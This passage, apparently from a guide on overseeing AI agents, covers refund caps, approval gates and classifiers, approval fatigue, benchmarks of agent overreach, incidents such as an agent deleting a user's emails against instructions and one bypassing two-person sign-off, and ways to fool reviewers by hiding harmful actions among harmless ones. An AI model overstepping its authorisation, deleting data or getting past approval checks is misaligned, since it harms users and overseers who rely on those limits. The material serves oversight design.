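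The daily cap should cover any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, an agent that starts issuing refunds uncontrollably in the evening can use the rest of that day's cap and then all of the next day's. If refunds are spread over 12 hours, the agent normally pays about 750 dollars an hour, so adding an hourly cap of 1,500 dollars leaves room for busy periods and limits the payout to that amount if the problem is found within an hour.

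The payment provider or the harness has to keep the running total where the agent can't edit it. It should count each refund before sending it, so that a lost confirmation can't leave a completed payment out of the total. A third rule should limit the combined refunds on an order to what the customer paid, or the agent could get around the 100-dollar limit by splitting a larger refund.

The caps also hold if people start to exploit the agent. If customers discover that it pays any claim under 100 dollars without asking for a photograph, far more than 0.5% of refunds may be wrong, but the daily maximum stays the same. The drawback is that 400 legitimate refunds of average size use up the whole cap, so after a faulty batch of kettles, some customers would have to wait for a clerk.

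### When an agent may act alone

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an agent by default never takes an irreversible action by itself. The PocketOS case supports this rule, because much of the harm fell on rental firms and their customers, who had no say in the agent's access. A spending cap cannot limit some harms, such as the disclosure of a diagnosis. Agents can also repeat a mistake very quickly. An agent that misreads a refund policy may issue hundreds of wrong refunds in a single morning.

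Having a person check every refund costs money, though. If a clerk needs two minutes for each one, 300 refunds take ten hours. At 20 dollars an hour, that costs 200 dollars a day, more than the 150 dollars the shop would lose on average to wrong refunds. Skipping the checks therefore saves the shop at least 50 dollars a day, but one runaway that reaches the cap would cancel 240 days of that minimum saving. As a compromise, a clerk could check only the larger refunds.

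Card fraud is a stronger case for automatic action because waiting also does harm that may be hard to undo. While a block waits for approval, a thief can keep buying things. A wrong block may leave a cardholder unable to pay at a till, but the bank can lift it within minutes. Hsu and colleagues' draft for financial firms includes card blocks among transactions within set bounds. Those bounds should include a limit on blocks per hour, since 100,000 wrong blocks caused by a faulty rule on a Saturday are much harder to put right than one.

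A sensible rule is to let an agent act alone only when controls outside the agent limit both the worst single loss and the total loss, someone can correct mistakes quickly, and waiting would do more harm than the expected mistakes. Small refunds and temporary card blocks can meet these conditions. Deleting a database rarely does, because one command may destroy everything and storing an unwanted database for two more days costs little. Granting access should wait for a person's approval, but suspending a suspicious account can meet the conditions, much like blocking a card. A person usually has time to read a legal filing before it is submitted.

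Replies to customers are harder to classify, because the shop can't recall even a harmless one. The shop could let the agent send a fixed message to the address on the order, with only the delivery date filled in. The agent would still need a clerk to send any reply it writes freely, because that reply could include another customer's details or promise a refund the shop doesn't owe.

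## Approval before an action: people and classifiers

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or an automatic check approves it. A clerk who has to send each of the agent's free-form replies acts as one. The gate protects customers only if the clerk reads the replies. Most of the evidence on how carefully people review proposed actions comes from coding agents, whose users may face hundreds of approval requests a day.

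### Four choices in designing a gate

Whoever sets up a gate has to choose which actions reach it, what information the approver gets, who or what approves, and what happens after a refusal. The table compares three coding products in which a model approves actions. The details on Claude Code come from Anthropic's accounts; those on OpenAI's Codex come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026); and those on Cursor come from *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

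| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | Cursor, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the gate | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Actions that no allowed list or sandbox covers |
| What the approver gets | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The planned action and recent context | The action, its context and any project file the approver opens |
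| Who approves | A separate model | A separate Codex agent | A small, fast model |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason; after repeated blocks, the user decides | The agent gets the reason; repeated refusals end the run | The agent gets an explanation and may ask the user |

The number of approval requests depends heavily on which actions require approval. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and asked the user after the other three.

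The products also differ in what the approver can read. Cursor's approver can open a script before the agent runs it, which helps when the command contains only the script's name. But a file can contain text meant to mislead the approver. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Claude Code's classifier is not shown tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them.

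The designer also has to decide how long an approval lasts. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Session-wide approval is convenient for running tests, but for sending email it would mean approving messages before they are written.

### How carefully people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something larger to judge. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so neither figure directly measures attention.

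An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

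| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup for it.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they get so many requests. However, each tester got only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following each person through a session.

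Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published these results a week before making auto mode the default on several subscription plans. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer would be with her own company's database. Even so, they missed more than four in five dangerous commands while still fresh, so fatigue can't be the only cause.

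*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their own work and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

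Constant prompts also lead people to weaken the approval step. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which permits almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Auto mode's three tiers

Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

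1. Actions that a fixed rule allows run at once. These include reading and searching files, and anything covered by a narrow permission the user has written. Claude Code suspends broad permissions, such as one for any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

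The classifier works in two steps. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, it runs. If the filter blocks it, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers, and the second answer decides. In March 2026, Anthropic published these results:

| Test set | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
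|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step only reconsiders blocked actions, so it can release them but never add new blocks. It cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also releases some dangerous actions. An operator building a gate for high-stakes actions might prefer to leave out the second step and have a person review whatever the quick filter flags.

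The 52 overreaching actions are the most realistic test of misses, because they come from sessions in which Claude went further than an employee wanted. But the sample is small, so nine misses in 52 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic's current documented rules require the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, but a deny rule in the settings is safer because the message may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session.

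When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. Each time the agent retries a harmful action, the classifier has another chance to miss it. With an independent 17% miss rate on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower for repeated commands, because the classifier will usually judge them the same way, but retries still need a limit. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

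Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of approval in real use, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of any harm and judged whether the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" starts at about the level of deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also don't give the rate of harm in ordinary sessions, because they cover only flagged ones.

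Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it called auto mode arguably a regression for anyone who already checks every action carefully. This is consistent with the 89% result, because the testers in that study worked through a series of routine prompts, which is very different from an engineer stopping to check one deletion.

### When the command hides its effect

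Even a careful approver can't judge a command whose effect depends on another file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes a project's temporary build files and rebuilds them. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what the command deletes. It removes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another.

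Their system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the workspace.
2. It runs the command with no network access and records the effects.
3. It gives a separate model a short report of the changed files, any secrets the command read and any connections it attempted.
4. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

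The researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the agent and the approving model the same. Harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 development tasks. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool hid the damage, they fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

These rates don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the test used a different model as the classifier. The researchers also built Caper and the 102 tasks themselves. However, a further test supports the idea that better information improves approval decisions. They made a harmless twin of each dangerous task, with the same request and command. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had only the conversation, but 1.0% when it had Caper's report. It also let through less harm with the report.

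This method doesn't work for payments or messages, because Caper can't take back anything that leaves the sandbox.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included answering email and travelling to an airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

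| Condition | Participants | How decisions worked | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | The participant decided every time | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automatic review | 44 | A model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant | 10.0 | 54% |
| User-written rules | 35 | The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

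The user-written rules gave the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The second difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three conditions. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

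Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

In the automatic-review condition, the model correctly flagged all seven overreach actions and sent them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A correct flag helps only if the person who receives it makes a good decision.

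An approved overreach action may be harmless. Thirty-one participants had rules that led to a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight. All of them approved the call, and many people would welcome that kind of help. The day was simulated, so no real money or private messages were at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group late in recruitment, but the result was similar without them.

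The rules could have worked better if more participants had chosen "never" for reading private information. Both actions that did this were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting any required task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know which actions were coming, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open. The shop knows its agent's job in advance, so it can write rules that decide more cases without asking. For example, a ban on refunds to a different card prevents a whole class of mistakes, whereas a rule to ask about refunds only adds prompts.

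### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The table applies Anthropic's published rates.

| Approver | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions and rejects 3% of all requests | 8.6 | 299 |
| Classifier with the 11% miss rate from the August study | 1.1 | 40 |
| Classifier with the 17% miss rate from March | 1.7 | 40 |

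The person rejects 300 requests in total, of which 1.4 are harmful on average. The classifier blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. With either miss rate, it lets through one or two harmful actions, compared with eight or nine for the person. But fewer than one in five of the actions it blocks are harmful, because harmful actions are so rare.

The direction of the comparison is probably right for coding agents, but the rates may not apply to other work. The human miss rate comes from testers with nothing at stake, and the 3% rejection rate includes actions that users simply didn't want. The classifier's 11% comes from clearly dangerous commands. Its 17% comes from an earlier version tested on only 52 subtler cases. The 0.4% comes from the work of Anthropic's own employees.

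To tell whether one of the shop's refunds is wrong, an approver has to know what happened to the order, so a classifier that does well on shell commands might miss most wrong refunds.

The table also gives every harmful action equal weight. Stopping nine minor actions matters little if the tenth, which the classifier allows, deletes the customer database. And if all ten have the same cause, as in the runaway refunds, a classifier that misses one may well miss the rest.

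### When one model checks another

Many people object that a classifier will share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to review their agents, so a misunderstanding that leads an agent to propose a harmful action could also lead the reviewer to allow it. The March results partly support this objection, since an agent that takes "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push and a classifier that accepts it as consent are making the same mistake.

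One reply is that the two models work from different information. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. When Anthropic included those explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. Withholding tool results from the classifier also makes it harder for planted text to mislead both models, though the agents' strong results in the injection tests came more from the agents' models than from the classifier.

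The models also have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent has to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Despite any weaknesses it shared with the agent, it refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in their tests on artificial cases.

These replies are weaker if a model hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against such a model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. A reviewer from a different developer might make fewer of the same mistakes as the agent, but it would still be a language model judging from incomplete information.

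For the most serious actions, an operator shouldn't depend on any model's judgement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and finds that 12 enforce their limits through ordinary code or a person's decision. Users of the five commercial agents it examines often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. An operator can avoid that choice for some actions by giving the agent a credential that doesn't permit them or setting a rule that always refuses them.

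### Where to put the gates

The evidence favours placing a few approval gates on stage 5 actions and showing the approver exactly which resource each action will affect.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show why more approval requests can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If the system sends the reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the 64% it scores as riskiest, that share falls to 42%.

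Turan's result follows from the assumed fatigue, so an operator can't use it to decide how many requests are too many. But it shows that an attacker can get past a gate by hiding a harmful action behind harmless ones. In the simulation, one harmful action hidden behind 50 harmless ones gets through 40% of the time if the system asks for approval of 88% of routine actions.

The shop doesn't need prompts for reading help pages, running code in a sound sandbox or making changes that have passed the recovery test. It can control live reads by limiting where data can go, and its existing caps can control small refunds. Free-form replies, larger refunds, deletions and changes to access rights still need prompts. If these make up 50 of 10,000 actions, a clerk can spend a minute on each and finish in under an hour, compared with 167 hours for reviewing every action.

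Fewer requests won't help if the clerk can't tell what each one would do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with people checking better when they have something concrete to look at. A refund request should show the customer, the order, the amount and any earlier refunds, and a request to send a reply should show the full text and the recipient's address.

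If the agent changes the amount or the recipient after the clerk approves, the harness should ask again. If nobody answers, the action shouldn't run. The shop can also test its clerks by occasionally inserting a wrong request that the harness will never carry out. If they approve most of these, the shop should take the action away from the agent or put a firm limit on it.

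## Testing whether an agent stays at its stage, and moving it

The shop wants a clerk to approve every free-form reply before it goes out. It can put that rule in the agent's prompt, which works only as long as the model follows it, or have the harness hold each reply until the clerk responds.

Instructions and enforced limits need different tests. An enforced limit is ordinary software, so a tester can try to get past it, and if one attempt works, the limit has failed. Testing an instruction means measuring how often the model follows it, across many tasks and under pressure.

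### How often agents go beyond an instruction

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark built from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of unauthorised actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there under the user's name. The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

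The tests deliberately left forbidden actions possible. For example, an agent with no authority to delete files could still delete them, but it could also complete the task without doing so. It could also ask a simulated user, who answered only when contacted and refused anything outside the authorisation.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent took at least one unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

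| Comparison | Runs outside the authorisation |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Task completed or not completed | 19.1% or about 20% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |
| Planted hostile instruction or ordinary pressure, in matched tasks | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Overstepping caused direct harm or did not, in matched tasks | 17.9% or 20.8% |

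More reasoning didn't reduce overstepping overall, and neither did success at the task. A shop that measures only how many complaints its agent resolves would therefore miss most of this behaviour. Testing only against attacks would also miss much of it, because ordinary pressure, such as a message from another person or a note in the agent's memory, led to more overstepping than hostile instructions did. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping was not statistically significant.

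The lower rate among agents that consulted the user is encouraging, but it's only a correlation. Those agents may have been more cautious in other ways, although the difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of work. Consulting a real person may also help less, because the simulated user never approved overreach, while participants in Yan's study of permission rules often did when an assistant asked.

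Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation on one of them. That rate is probably too high for everyday work, because the tasks came from situations that had already led agents astray. It could also be too low, because the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, and the tasks were short. The 19.2% figure is better evidence that instructions are unreliable than of how often any particular agent will ignore them.

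### Stating the scope in the prompt

Telling an agent explicitly what it may do can make it much less likely to exceed its scope. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out the authorised scope. The agent exceeded that scope in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated it and 17.1% when it didn't.

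Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that follows a written boundary hasn't shown that it can infer one from the task. Stating the boundary in the prompt is also an easy improvement for an operator, since it takes only a sentence. But the shop should also test its agent without that sentence, because users will forget to write it and it may get lost in long sessions.

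The full study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, the coding agents with permissive frameworks overstepped substantially more than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. In one task, a routine data migration, all four of the tested agents leaked production credentials.

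### The deleted emails, February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

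Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake" and that the full inbox was too large for the safeguards she had written into the prompt. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the likely cause is that the agent's software shortened its context to fit all the mail and apparently lost the instruction to wait.

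The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so this answer doesn't rule out the explanation about context. Accounts of the damage also differ slightly. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete emails.

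Yue's instruction described a stage 3 agent, which reads a mailbox and makes suggestions. But the agent could always delete mail, so it was at stage 4 if she could restore the messages herself and stage 5 if she couldn't. Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox showed that the agent followed the instruction when there was little mail to read. A read-only credential would have prevented it from deleting mail in either inbox.

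### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for similar failures. A language model found 6,623 descriptions, in 4,367 posts, of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. The categories below are the most relevant to limits on access.

| Reported failure | Descriptions | Share of all 6,623 |
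|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed or disabled a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Created needless subagents or gave them too much power | 42 | 0.6% |

These counts don't measure how common the failures are. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and the classifier, tuned to avoid false positives, missed about a third of the failures. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. Bypassed controls make up only 1.3% of the Reddit descriptions, but 5 of the 17 participants asked about them had experienced one.

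Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. If that is right, the shop has to check the configuration and the logs rather than wait for clerks to complain that the agent has exceeded its limits.

### How a stage slips without anyone deciding it

An agent can reach a higher stage without approval. The table lists six ways this happens and what an operator would find in each case.

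| Cause | Example | Sign in the configuration or logs |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | An update adds a refund function to a connector approved for reading | The session's tool list differs from the approved inventory |
| Broad credential | The account for looking up orders can also edit them | The service lists permissions that the approval record doesn't |
| Found credential | The agent reads an access token in a project file | A request uses a credential that nobody assigned to the agent |
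| Shell | A command line can contact the payment service directly | The service receives calls that didn't come through the agent's payment tool |
| Subagent with wider rights | The agent hands a refund to a billing agent | A payment under another agent's identity follows a handover |
| Combination of tools | One tool reads customer records and another opens web pages | An outside request follows a private read in the same session |

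The shell, or command line, can make the agent's other limits irrelevant. For example, a program started from the shell can bypass the refund tool's 100-dollar limit if it has a network connection and a valid credential. A reviewer who finds a shell in the tool list should therefore rate the agent by the limits outside the shell, such as the sandbox, the network rules and the credential's permissions.

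An agent can also gain wider access by inheriting a person's credentials. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent with its own account wouldn't have had the engineer's rights by default. Its actions would also have appeared under its own name in the logs, which is why IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity.

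Combinations of calls are the hardest to spot because each call may be legitimate on its own. The monitor has to follow the whole session, or the whole chain of agents if they pass work to each other. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five other national cyber agencies, gives a hypothetical example. A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

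A program that exports the tool list, the credentials' permissions and the network rules each day, and compares them with the versions someone approved, would catch most of the changes in the first two rows. For the other rows, the operator needs logs from the services themselves, stored where the agent can't edit them. The harness should also check permissions at every call, because a check made only when the agent starts will miss permissions withdrawn later.

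### Stating the limits as a claim that can fail

A daily comparison needs an approved record. The Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft that Hsu and colleagues published for financial firms in September 2026, proposes a way to write one. Each profile covers a single deployment, meaning a particular model, harness, set of tools, credentials and environment, with a named owner.

In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues reviewed 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on its deployment as well as on the model.

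A profile describes the deployment on four axes. The table shows the profile of a version of the shop's agent that sends replies after a clerk approves them.

| Axis | The shop's claim | A finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | A clerk reviews and approves every reply | The clerk approves nearly everything within seconds |
| Operational design domain (where the agent is meant to work) | Complaints about household goods from domestic customers | The agent goes on to answer a lawyer's letter |
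| Action classes | Permitted: read orders, draft replies, send approved replies. Prohibited: pay refunds, change access rights, create other agents | The agent's credential can pay refunds |
| Control envelope (the safeguards around the agent) | A read-only database account, an approval gate and a protected log | The gate appears in the documents but is switched off |

The prohibited set is useful because if a record lists only permitted actions, a later reader can't tell whether someone decided to prohibit refunds or never considered them. A tester can also use the set as a list of tests, trying each prohibited action with the agent's credentials.

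The draft has three levels of evidence. For an asserted profile, the firm compiles the claim from its own documents and settings and runs no tests. For a validated profile, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. For a verified profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest level on any of its four axes, so if an assessor has verified the shop's action classes but the shop has only asserted its autonomy tier, the whole profile counts as asserted. A profile also has minimum conditions, called floors, such as "no attempted prohibited payment". Failing one blocks the profile however well the agent does on average.

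A profile expires after a set period, one month in the draft's two examples. It normally becomes void earlier if the firm adds a more consequential class of action, extends the agent to a new kind of work, removes a critical control, creates new routes for delegation, or changes the model or harness in a way that could affect behaviour. A firm that runs hundreds of agents on one platform can write a separate profile for the platform. If the platform exceeds its stated limits, the profiles of all the agents that rely on it become void too.

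### Why reflexive approvals change the classification

The autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it affects. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

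If the logs show that people consistently approve T2 actions without considering them, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the deployment as T3, whatever its settings. In practice, the agent is acting without a person's decision. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals that the tester plants and intercepts. Planted proposals are the best evidence, because fast approvals and few rejections may also mean that the agent's proposals are good.

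The shop accepted stage 5 on the condition that a clerk would check each reply, so reclassification invalidates the reason for granting the access, even though the agent's stage stays the same. The shop must then restore careful review, find a different control, or remove the send function.

In their draft, Hsu and colleagues leave open which patterns in an approval log show careful review, how many times to repeat a test, and who qualifies as an independent assessor. They also want to find out whether two firms would describe the same agent in the same terms. Until someone has tested this, the profile is more useful as a checklist for one firm than as a way to compare firms.

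### Moving an agent up

An agent that has done well at one stage hasn't shown that it will do well at the next, because it has never had the new tools. The shop can close part of that gap before the agent's actions have real effects. If it wants the agent to pay refunds, for example, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Test the limits.** A tester uses the agent's credentials to try everything that will remain forbidden, such as a refund of 101 dollars or one to a different card. A single success stops the promotion.
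2. **Do dry runs.** The agent works through old complaints. The harness records each refund it tries to pay and returns a simulated confirmation.
3. **Run it in shadow.** The agent receives live complaints, but the harness still holds back its refunds. A clerk decides each case without seeing the agent's decision, and someone reviews the differences.
4. **Allow one class of action.** The agent starts paying refunds of delivery charges, with a low daily cap. If that goes well, the shop raises the cap or adds another kind of refund.

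Dry runs take little effort and the shop can repeat them after every change, but old cases won't include new problems, such as a faulty product that goes on sale next month. Shadow operation uses realistic cases, but it takes a clerk's time and still doesn't show what happens after the agent acts. For example, a customer may dispute the amount of a refund, and the reviewer won't see how the agent would respond. The clerk can also be wrong, so the reviewer shouldn't count every difference as the agent's mistake.

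The agent shouldn't be able to tell that its refunds won't go through. The joint guidance warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and Anthropic's models took more risks when they believed their surroundings were simulated. If the prompt says "this is a test", the shop may not learn how the agent would handle real refunds.

Adding one class of action at a time makes problems easier to trace. If the shop adds refunds and external messages on the same day and complaints double, it won't know which to remove. After each addition, it should also recheck for dangerous combinations, such as a refund tool and access to strangers' emails.

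Two companies described in IMDA's framework have put similar ideas into practice. Dayos, which automates office work, scored each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone can undo the action, and whether a person can realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests automatically. For another 30%, it proposes fixes that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. The drugmaker MSD is building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

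Dayos's scheme is sensible overall, but its automatic tier includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos considers fully reversible. With audits every two weeks, someone could use wrongly granted access long before an audit reveals the mistake. These requests belong in the tier that requires approval unless the access is very limited.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent handles 300 refunds in shadow operation without a mistake. The calculation below shows how much this proves.

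1. Assume that the agent's true error rate is 1%, so each refund has a 99% chance of being right.
2. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 300 correct refunds in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.
3. An agent with a 1% error rate would therefore pass the trial about one time in twenty, and a worse agent would pass less often.
4. At 95% confidence, the shop can rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

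An agent with a perfect record over 300 trials could still do a lot of damage, since a 1% error rate means 100 bad actions in 10,000. At the 0.5% error rate assumed earlier for the shop's refunds, an agent would complete 300 trials without an error 22% of the time.

After n trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by n. The table shows how many trials the shop needs for lower limits, and how long they take at 300 refunds a day.

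| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Time for the clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | About 300 | About 470 | 1 day |
| Above 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 10 days |
| Above 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 100 days |

The acceptable rate depends on the action. For changes to a ticket's priority, 1% may be fine because a clerk can correct them. For refunds with firm caps, the shop might accept 0.5%. For deleting a customer database, even 0.01% could be too high, and confirming a rate that low would take months. The shop should withhold such an action from the agent or make it recoverable, since no trial of practical length could show that it is safe enough to allow.

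The shop also has to decide on the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the count after every mistake and stops when it gets 300 clean refunds in a row, it will eventually promote almost any agent. Even in ten separate batches of 300, an unchanged agent with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean batch. A new count is fair after a real fix, but the shop should keep the failed trials on record.

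### What clean trials leave out

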